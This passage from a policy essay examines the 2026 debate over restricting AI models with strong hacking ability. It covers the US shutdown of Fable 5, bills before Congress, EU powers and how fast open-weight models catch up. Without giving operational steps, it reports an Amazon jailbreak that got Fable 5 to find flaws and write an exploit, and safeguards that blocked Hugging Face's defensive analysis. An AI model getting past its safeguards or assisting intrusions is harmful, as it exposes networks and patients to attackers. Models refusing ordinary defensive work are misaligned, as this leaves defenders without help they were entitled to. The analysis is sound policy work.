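Limits on a model also affect people who protect networks, as *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out when the US government's restrictions took Fable 5 offline in June. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to use open-weight models or build their own, and argue that defenders who work at human speed will then be overwhelmed. They also argue that only agents that can attack can predict, at sufficient scale, which flaws an attacker would use.

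But much defensive automation does not require an attack. Anthropic used Claude to analyse enormous amounts of data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Models can also search logs, review code and write patches. Anthropic now runs Claude Security on Mythos 5.2, and customers of that product cannot aim the model at a live network. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of a set of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

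Testing live systems is harder to replace. Suppose the 300 clinics hire a security company to find out which are still exposed after the patch. The quickest reliable way would be to have a model try the exploit on every clinic and report where it works. The thief wants to do almost exactly the same thing, but without the clinics' consent.

A strict rule would forbid the test, so the company would have to use people, who are slower, while an attacker worked through the same list with an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by giving vetted testers models that refuse less. But a developer that makes such an exception has to verify who is asking and whether the clinics have agreed.

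## The case for wide release

Supporters of wide release want clinic technicians, researchers and hired testers to be able to use a strong model for security work without applying for access. They accept that thieves would get it too, but argue that thieves gain less from it than their victims do and will find a substitute if one developer turns them away. Some supporters want developers to keep the model on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse, while others also welcome published weights.

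### Why defenders may gain more

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe argues that defence was already going badly before AI. Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, says that when his employers had their own networks tested, the testers achieved their goals alarmingly often. He reasons that attackers could generally break in when they chose to, so more zero-days add little to what they can do. Defenders lacked the labour to fix known weaknesses that had built up over years, and Saxe hopes that each human security engineer might eventually have a hundred AI agents working through this backlog.

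In the clinics' case, a model helps the technician more than the thief. The thief needs one way in and may already have a stolen password. The technician comes only on Thursdays and has logs to read, updates to install and old accounts to close, and a model can do this work on the other six days.

Saxe credits the general form of this argument to Chris Rohlf, another security researcher. Rohlf (2024), in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, argued that defence is expensive and attack is cheap, so a tool that serves both helps the defender more. Even patchy adoption could make small-time ransomware unprofitable. Rohlf did not consider this certain, and noted that AI might produce more vulnerable code than it secures. Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, added that policy discussions usually count only the people who monitor running systems as defenders, and leave out the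 engineers who write the software. A verification programme for security professionals could easily exclude the programmers who introduced the vulnerabilities.

Defenders also know their own systems. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a bank can have a model scan its private source code, which an attacker usually cannot see. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, but a maintainer can still remove a flaw permanently, after which attackers can no longer use it.

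Restrictions also mainly limit the people who obey them. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter in June, after US export controls had taken Fable 5 offline. More than 100 people signed it, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signers argued that other models, including the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could do what had alarmed officials. Katie Moussouris, a signer who runs Luta Security, described finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix as a loop that defenders run every day. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that nobody can remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing bugs.

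However, Stamos relied on a limit he describes in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026): Fable could prove a flaw was real, but only the Mythos models, then reserved for vetted organisations, could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attacks. Supporting his letter was therefore consistent with wanting to block automated attacks.

If public models are good enough for attackers, they are also good enough for many defenders, which weakens the claim that restricting stronger models harms defenders. R Street notes that the public Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) gives the example of AISLE, which hunts for bugs with a mix of proprietary and open models at a fraction of the cost of brute-force searches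 with frontier models.

The two claims are consistent only if attackers and defenders differ in skill. Uren (2026) judges in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models help expert hackers work faster but cannot yet run a whole campaign on request. An expert attacker can make up for a weaker model, while a less skilled technician on the defending side may need the best one.

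### The missing surge in attacks

Saxe's main evidence is that breaches have not surged since AI models became able to find zero-days. If attackers had been short of zero-days, he argues, there would have been a surge, and defenders would have noticed at least some of the extra intrusions. He repeated the point in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview given after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By then, he said, defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers still mostly tricked people or used known bugs. He concluded that releasing Mythos and GPT-5.6 faster would have done more good than harm.

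In the same interview he gave a reason to doubt this evidence. Ransomware gangs are businesses, he said, and there is no reason to expect them to adopt AI faster than a consulting firm does. The lack of a surge may therefore show only that criminals have been slow to adopt AI. He thought it reasonable to expect cybercrime to get a lot worse over the next few years, and he wanted policymakers to take seriously the possibility that attackers suddenly gain large numbers of AI agents.

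Opponents of restrictions also disagree about how attackers get in. Saxe believes that they do so most often by tricking people. Resilient Cyber's *Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem* cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches as finding that exploiting vulnerabilities is now the most common route. If so, better exploits would help attackers more than Saxe allows. Cheap labour would also help them, even without zero-days.

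### Four earlier disputes over dual-use tools

Saxe says people raised the same fear about strong encryption in the 1990s and later about Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux, a free operating system with many built-in security tools. He says the case for openness won each time because it was correct. He gives no details, and the history supports him better in some cases than in others.

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only weakened versions, many with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of these keys in eight days. The government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000. The damage outlasted the rules because many web servers still accepted the weak versions, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force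 modern connections to use them.

Restricting encryption plainly hurt defenders, and the episode is good evidence that governments struggle to contain software. But encryption protects information and cannot break into a computer system, and officials mainly feared that they would no longer be able to read other people's messages. The episode is therefore poor evidence that releasing an attack tool is safe.

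Metasploit is a closer precedent. H. D. Moore released it in 2003 as a free collection of ready-made exploits, so that a tester could pick one, enter a target and run it. Critics said it would arm people who could not write exploits themselves, and it did, but it also became standard equipment for professional testers. In 2015 the US government proposed export rules on "intrusion software" so broad that security companies feared they would need licences to share exploits with their own foreign staff. The government withdrew the draft, and in 2017 negotiators including Moussouris secured international exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

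However, a Metasploit user has to choose the exploit and decide what to do once inside. Zhuo and colleagues write that automated tools follow programmed rules to attack known flaws, while AI agents adapt to unfamiliar systems and find new ways in. Metasploit would not have had an exploit for the clinics' missing check, because nobody knew about the flaw.

Cobalt Strike, a commercial relative of Metasploit, imitates an intruder already inside a network. Its makers vetted buyers, but criminals used pirated copies. In 2023 Microsoft linked the ransomware families that relied on such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations. Supporters of wide release can cite this as a failure of vetting, though opponents can reply that a good attack tool did a great deal of harm once criminals had it.

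Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input until it crashes. In the late 1980s Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin crashed at least a quarter of the Unix utilities they tested this way. Google now fuzzes open-source projects for free, and by August 2023 its service had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers use fuzzers too, but maintainers can run one before they publish their code. Fuzzing is the best precedent for Saxe's case when it comes to finding flaws. It is a weaker precedent for exploiting them, because an expert still has to work out whether a crash is useful and build an attack from it, while a model can do that work as well.

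Supporters of full disclosure published security flaws immediately, so that users could protect themselves and companies that ignored private warnings would have to act. In 2001 a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, blamed published exploit code for helping worms such as Code Red to spread. Most researchers came to favour a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days.

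That outcome gives some support to a head start. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, thought the limited release of Mythos was in many respects the responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, though he complained that Anthropic had shown the public too little to judge it. A deadline makes sense for disclosing a single flaw, because the danger falls as users install the patch. But a model can keep finding new flaws, and nobody has set an equivalent deadline for releasing a model.

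### Who goes without

Many attacks hit small organisations. Verizon's report, as summarised by Axios, found that at least one in five incidents last year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those attacks involved a vulnerability, the problem that a model's bug-finding addresses most directly. Saxe describes regional hospital networks where the security staff may be one IT person and a colleague who has picked up some security skills.

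Few such organisations have direct access to restricted models. OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in Daybreak in September. If hundreds of thousands need such tools, as Anthropic estimated, Daybreak covered about one in a hundred of them at best. R Street argues that "the little guy tends to lose" when somebody rations access, and these figures support that claim. But they don't measure how many of the excluded organisations suffered an attack that a restricted model would have prevented, and R Street doesn't provide a count.

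Independent researchers had no general route to Mythos between April and October, and they still cannot apply on their own for Anthropic's tier for professional testers. Anthropic gives open-source contributors six months of its general Claude subscription, but a maintainer who applies based on a package needs, for example, 500 other code repositories that depend on it or 200,000 downloads a month. A volunteer who maintains a small but important library might not qualify. OpenAI's comparable offer, announced in March, included only "conditional access" to its security scanner (Willison, 2026).

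Wider access can also burden the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because many people using a strong model can send them more reports of flaws than they can read. The Linux Foundation (2026) warned of an unprecedented influx of such reports when it announced $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies and AI developers.

Computing may cost less than the time of the people who must act on the results. A million-line program is roughly ten million tokens, so one reading by Mythos Preview would have cost about $250 at April's price, and one by Mythos 5.2 would cost about $80. A serious search costs more, since the model must make many passes and generate a lot of text, but people must then decide which findings are real and fix them.

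*The Dual-Use Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this worry to wide release itself, pointing out that small organisations may lack the expertise to use defensive AI even if it improves faster than offensive AI. The clinic could get access right away and still wait days for someone who can use it.

### The developers' subsidies

Anthropic and OpenAI answer that they can help small defenders without removing the restrictions. Anthropic's $35 million fund starts with a few large pilot grants of Claude credits. They go to organisations that help maintainers, for work such as patching live flaws, automating repairs in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The grants may provide some of the labour that volunteers lack, but the first ones will reach few volunteers.

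In October, Anthropic (2026) added OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models. The company conceded that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that only projects that opt in receive the reports, and that no person reviews them before they go out. Maintainers get the findings sooner but must weed out the false ones themselves.

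OpenAI does more of the checking in Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts validate findings and test patches. So far the project has identified 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and produced 661 patches. Maintainers have accepted 458 patches, which is most of those produced but only about a quarter of the number of issues found.

The largest subsidy is OpenAI's $1 billion in Daybreak access, which the company announced on 3 September and is offering first in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that critical infrastructure operators have long lacked staff and time as well as money. The commitment therefore also covers training and technical support, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One pilot gives local governments and water systems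 hands-on help checking findings and organising repairs.

If $1 billion were divided among 100,000 organisations, each would get $10,000, enough to pay for a good deal of scanning but not for a member of staff. The money largely resolves the complaint about price until it runs out. OpenAI still decides who qualifies, so the objection to a developer making that choice remains.

### Monitored services and open weights

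In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe distinguishes between a model that runs on its developer's computers and one that anybody can download. An attacker who uses a provider's service leaves a record, which exposes his methods and targets if the provider later discovers him. Saxe thinks this risk kept many attackers away. GLM-5.2 removes it for anyone with eight high-end chips, and he expects criminals to sell access to private copies as they already sell malware. He wants defenders and the companies that build their tools to get the best closed models quickly, even if some attackers get them too.

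Resilient Cyber supports the point with the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic caught because the attackers were using its servers. The newsletter argues that nobody would have known about the campaign if the attackers had used a private model. That is an overstatement, because victims can also detect intruders in their own networks, but each victim would have seen only its own part of the campaign.

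Monitoring does not deter everyone. Uren describes a man in Addis Ababa, apparently with little skill, who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both monitored services. Investigators learned what he had done from files on a hacked server he was using, which also held his CV. Uren concludes that governments cannot keep strong models from criminals and should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

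Others regard open weights as a benefit in themselves. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on Claude and Fable blocked the work, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. CEPA's *Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands* cites this as a reason to embrace open models, including Chinese ones. Verified access might have solved the same problem, but a company under attack has no time to apply for it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more generally that open models give defenders the same class of tools as attackers, though the company's business depends on hosting such models.

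Wide use can still include checks. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for widespread deployment and treats trusted access programmes as part of it. Saxe himself says he would support locking a model down if the evidence supported it, though a developer could do so only if it had kept the weights private.

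## The case for governments deciding who gets access

Whether a developer picks partners, checks identities, blocks automated attacks or opens its model to everyone, the developer makes the decision. Supporters of a government role object to this because a model that can break into defended networks has military value, and states do not usually let a manufacturer choose which foreign companies and governments may have such technology. When Anthropic selected the members of Project Glasswing, it also decided which countries' companies could use its model to search their own code first.

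Officials may also know things about an applicant that a developer cannot find out. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the US government worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecoms provider. Anthropic chose partners mainly by how many people an attack on them would harm, and a big telecoms company ranks highly on that measure regardless of its foreign ties. A government can also set rules for every developer in its territory, which Anthropic cannot do.

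Opponents doubt that officials understand these models well enough to control access, and fear that officials will use that power to punish companies they dislike. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and model reviews can be used both for safety and to discipline a company that does not comply. This concern had a basis, because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

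### From a White House objection to a voluntary framework

The US government first intervened to keep a partner programme small. Around the start of May, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 companies. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, found it funny that officials had cracked down on the more cautious developer. They had not objected to OpenAI offering GPT-5.5, with safeguards, to any customer, although AISI's tests suggested it might be better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

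Uren wanted the government to monitor what models could do before regulating them. Officials could count the zero-days each new model found, check whether software makers were fixing them, and test what older models could do. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, had already used older commercial and open-weight models, with a good harness, to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. If an expert can do that, Uren argued, restricting the newest models to a White House-approved group for 90 days would probably achieve less than officials hoped.

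In May, President Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Glasswing.

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of cyber capability and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could do three things:

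- ask during development whether its model is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, so the government would get access even before a group like Glasswing. News reports usually described the 30 days as a period before public release. Trump also told the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A government that helped choose the partners could include some of these hospitals, banks and utilities.

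Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nevertheless describes the classified test as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need. The test is also the best available answer to the complaint about expertise, since officials who can measure a model's hacking ability depend less on what its developer tells them.

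### The directive of 12 June

The government acted ten days later, before the framework existed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

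Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The directive therefore covered a French engineer in New York as well as one in Paris, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

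Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out Anthropic's odd position. The Pentagon considered the company too dangerous for the government's own use, while the Commerce Department considered its models too dangerous for foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive blocking foreign access as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

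On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to explain his decision. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they said they understood that he had used an "is informed" notice, with which the department tells one company that a particular product needs a licence. They asked questions that a published procedure would have answered in advance: what evidence pointed to military intelligence use, who had tested the model, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first.

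### What Amazon found, and why its seriousness was in doubt

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same tasks to weaker models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

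Anthropic also argued that the Amazon researchers' method had reached only the outer edge of what Fable blocks. The company sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly too far still doesn't reach the dangerous ones. A comparable request for the clinics' software would be to read the code and fix whatever was wrong with it. That is ordinary defensive work, and although the answer would also help a thief, he could have got it from the weaker models.

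Anthropic's first description of the method was a little too reassuring. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic did not mention an exploit until 30 June, though it said from the start that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

The administration complained instead that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to concerns Amazon had raised about jailbreaking, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If so, officials may have been reacting as much to the company's conduct as to the flaw. Semafor reports that other companies had also sent warnings.

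Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the shutdown, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

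Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose, but it is specific, and the government offered nothing comparable in response. The CAISI result also changes the argument about expertise, because it shows that the government had people who could judge Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to attack those safeguards before launch. Nothing public shows that Lutnick had those experts' assessment when he signed the letter.

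### Approved customers and the return of the models

On 26 June the government shaped two releases. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone, but at the administration's request it started with about 20 customers. AsiaOne says the administration approved them, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. The company said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model".

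Hours later Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could return to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick listed them in an annex to a new letter. He allowed foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic to use the model, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had the strong safeguards. That decision makes more sense if the danger lies in who is using a model rather than in what the model will do, because Mythos was going to named institutions and Fable would have been open to anyone with an account.

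Personal relations seem to have mattered in the talks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction. If officials are applying a technical standard, a company should not need to choose its negotiator so carefully.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said that in return it had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. It promised designated government partners early access to future models that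 advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, share threat reports before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic and other companies began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

These were substantial concessions for a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. Mythos 5 remained more restricted than Fable, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its remaining domestic and foreign Glasswing partners. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

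### Is the framework still voluntary?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order in practice created an involuntary preapproval system, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, agrees. No statute forced OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, but the company had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

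Officials finished the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but kept it secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who could read it. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, says secrecy could, for example, let an administration name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

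That is hypothetical, and the evidence from June is mixed. It is reasonable to suspect that the directive was punishment for Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. But the government lifted it within three weeks and also delayed OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

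After the order, Just Security argued that the government could not lawfully require preclearance without a statute authorizing it. The Commerce Department then relied on export law, which Congress did not write to cover chatbots. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would bind both this administration and the next.

### Bills before Congress

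The main House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It provides for outside evaluators to assess how well the largest developers control catastrophic risk. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Evaluators would need a licence from the Commerce Department and would have to show they are independent of the AI industry.

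The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or one in which it helped with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. The definition fits an attack on a power grid much better than the cheap, numerous attacks that worry people who want to limit automation. A thief who robbed 300 clinics for $90,000 would fall far short of the threshold, and so would a thousand such thieves if each theft counted as a separate incident.

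The bill excludes information that the public can get in similar form elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". The exclusion would therefore not cover Anthropic's main defence in the June dispute, that rival models could find the same flaws. The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally good hacking models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law.

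Senators have been negotiating a separate draft bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic has also written a bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could take payment from the developers they evaluate, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report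 an imminent risk.

The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

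If this had been the only route in June, Commerce would almost certainly have lost. It would have had to show that a bypass threatened imminent disaster, even though other models could find the flaws it exposed. Anthropic can reasonably call that a protection against arbitrary orders. But a court would also need time to hear a stronger case, and an attacker with a serious jailbreak could use the model in the meantime. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

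The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

### What the European Union can do

The European Union already has a statute covering general-purpose models, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model through an API or other technical access, including the source code.

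The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses systemic risk, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. It also applies to open-weight models at that level, though a recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

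This is closer to the public, rule-based process that critics of the June directive wanted. But the Commission can only keep a model out of the European market or set conditions for its sale there. It cannot make an American company supply a model that the US government wants to hold back, which was the problem Europeans had in June.

### Allies, foreign staff and nationality

European officials and other US allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get Mythos or Fable. Anthropic had put organisations in more than 15 countries on its Glasswing list in early June, but when Mythos 5 became available again, the approved institutions were American. An ally that wanted the model now had to satisfy both Anthropic's criteria and the Commerce Department's, and only Anthropic had published any criteria.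 In October it was still unclear whether the secret framework stops developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments.

A government has a reason to give its own country access first, because each foreign partner is another place from which a rival state could steal access to a model that can find flaws in anyone's software. However, countries share software, so if a British telecoms company finds a flaw in a widely used program and reports it, American users get the patch too. Keeping allies out therefore deprives the United States of some of the defence it wanted from the model.

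Nationality is also a poor guide to what an individual will do. Suppose the researcher who found the missing check is a Canadian living in Chicago, and the thief was born in Ohio. The original directive would have required her, but not him, to have a licence to use Fable. A foreign intelligence service could get around the rule with an American's stolen account, much as the French-speaking activist used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The 26 June letter partly fixed this by approving institutions together with their foreign employees. A Canadian could then use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at a Canadian one.

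Rules based on nationality also apply to the developer's own staff. For two weeks, Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign engineers could work with its two newest models, while it was trying to repair their safeguards.

The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by avoiding American AI and turning to Chinese models. Many of those are open-weight, so neither Washington nor Beijing could later cut off a government that had downloaded one.

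## How soon the same capability is freely available

The five views differ first on how long a restriction remains effective. Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get an unrestricted substitute, most likely another company's open-weight model.

### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking apart a compiled program. Eighteen of the tasks require little more than a technical background, while the eight hardest usually require more than ten years of security experience. AISI then looked for older closed models that scored about the same as the open ones and counted the months between their releases.

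GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated networks. In "The Last Ones" it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

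The resulting gap of 4 to 7 months is narrower than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American testers at CAISI, supports the main comparison, also putting the model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6.

Attackers who wait also pay less, both for short tasks and for runs on whole networks. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

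AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also has far fewer networks than short tasks, and treats the network comparison as weaker evidence. More seriously, every closed model in these comparisons predates April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

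### Catching up with Mythos Preview

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July, has had mixed results. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it finished "The Last Ones" in only 1 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it just over three months earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports mixed results. Kimi K3 was much steadier than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but produced no verified solutions on the firm's harder set.

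A month later Z.ai closed much of the gap in exploit building. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April, at 57.2%. The test setups may differ, but the scores suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

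Z.ai gave its existing model, GLM-5.2, further training in a larger set of simulated workspaces, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. A lag measured in July could therefore shrink by August without anyone training a model from scratch.

In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would reach Mythos's level within 6 to 12 months. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), said that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and has a commercial interest in alarm about open weights. GLM-5.3 is also only one model, fewer than the "many" Anthropic predicted, but it came less than four months after the forecast.

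### Why Epoch AI's figure is higher

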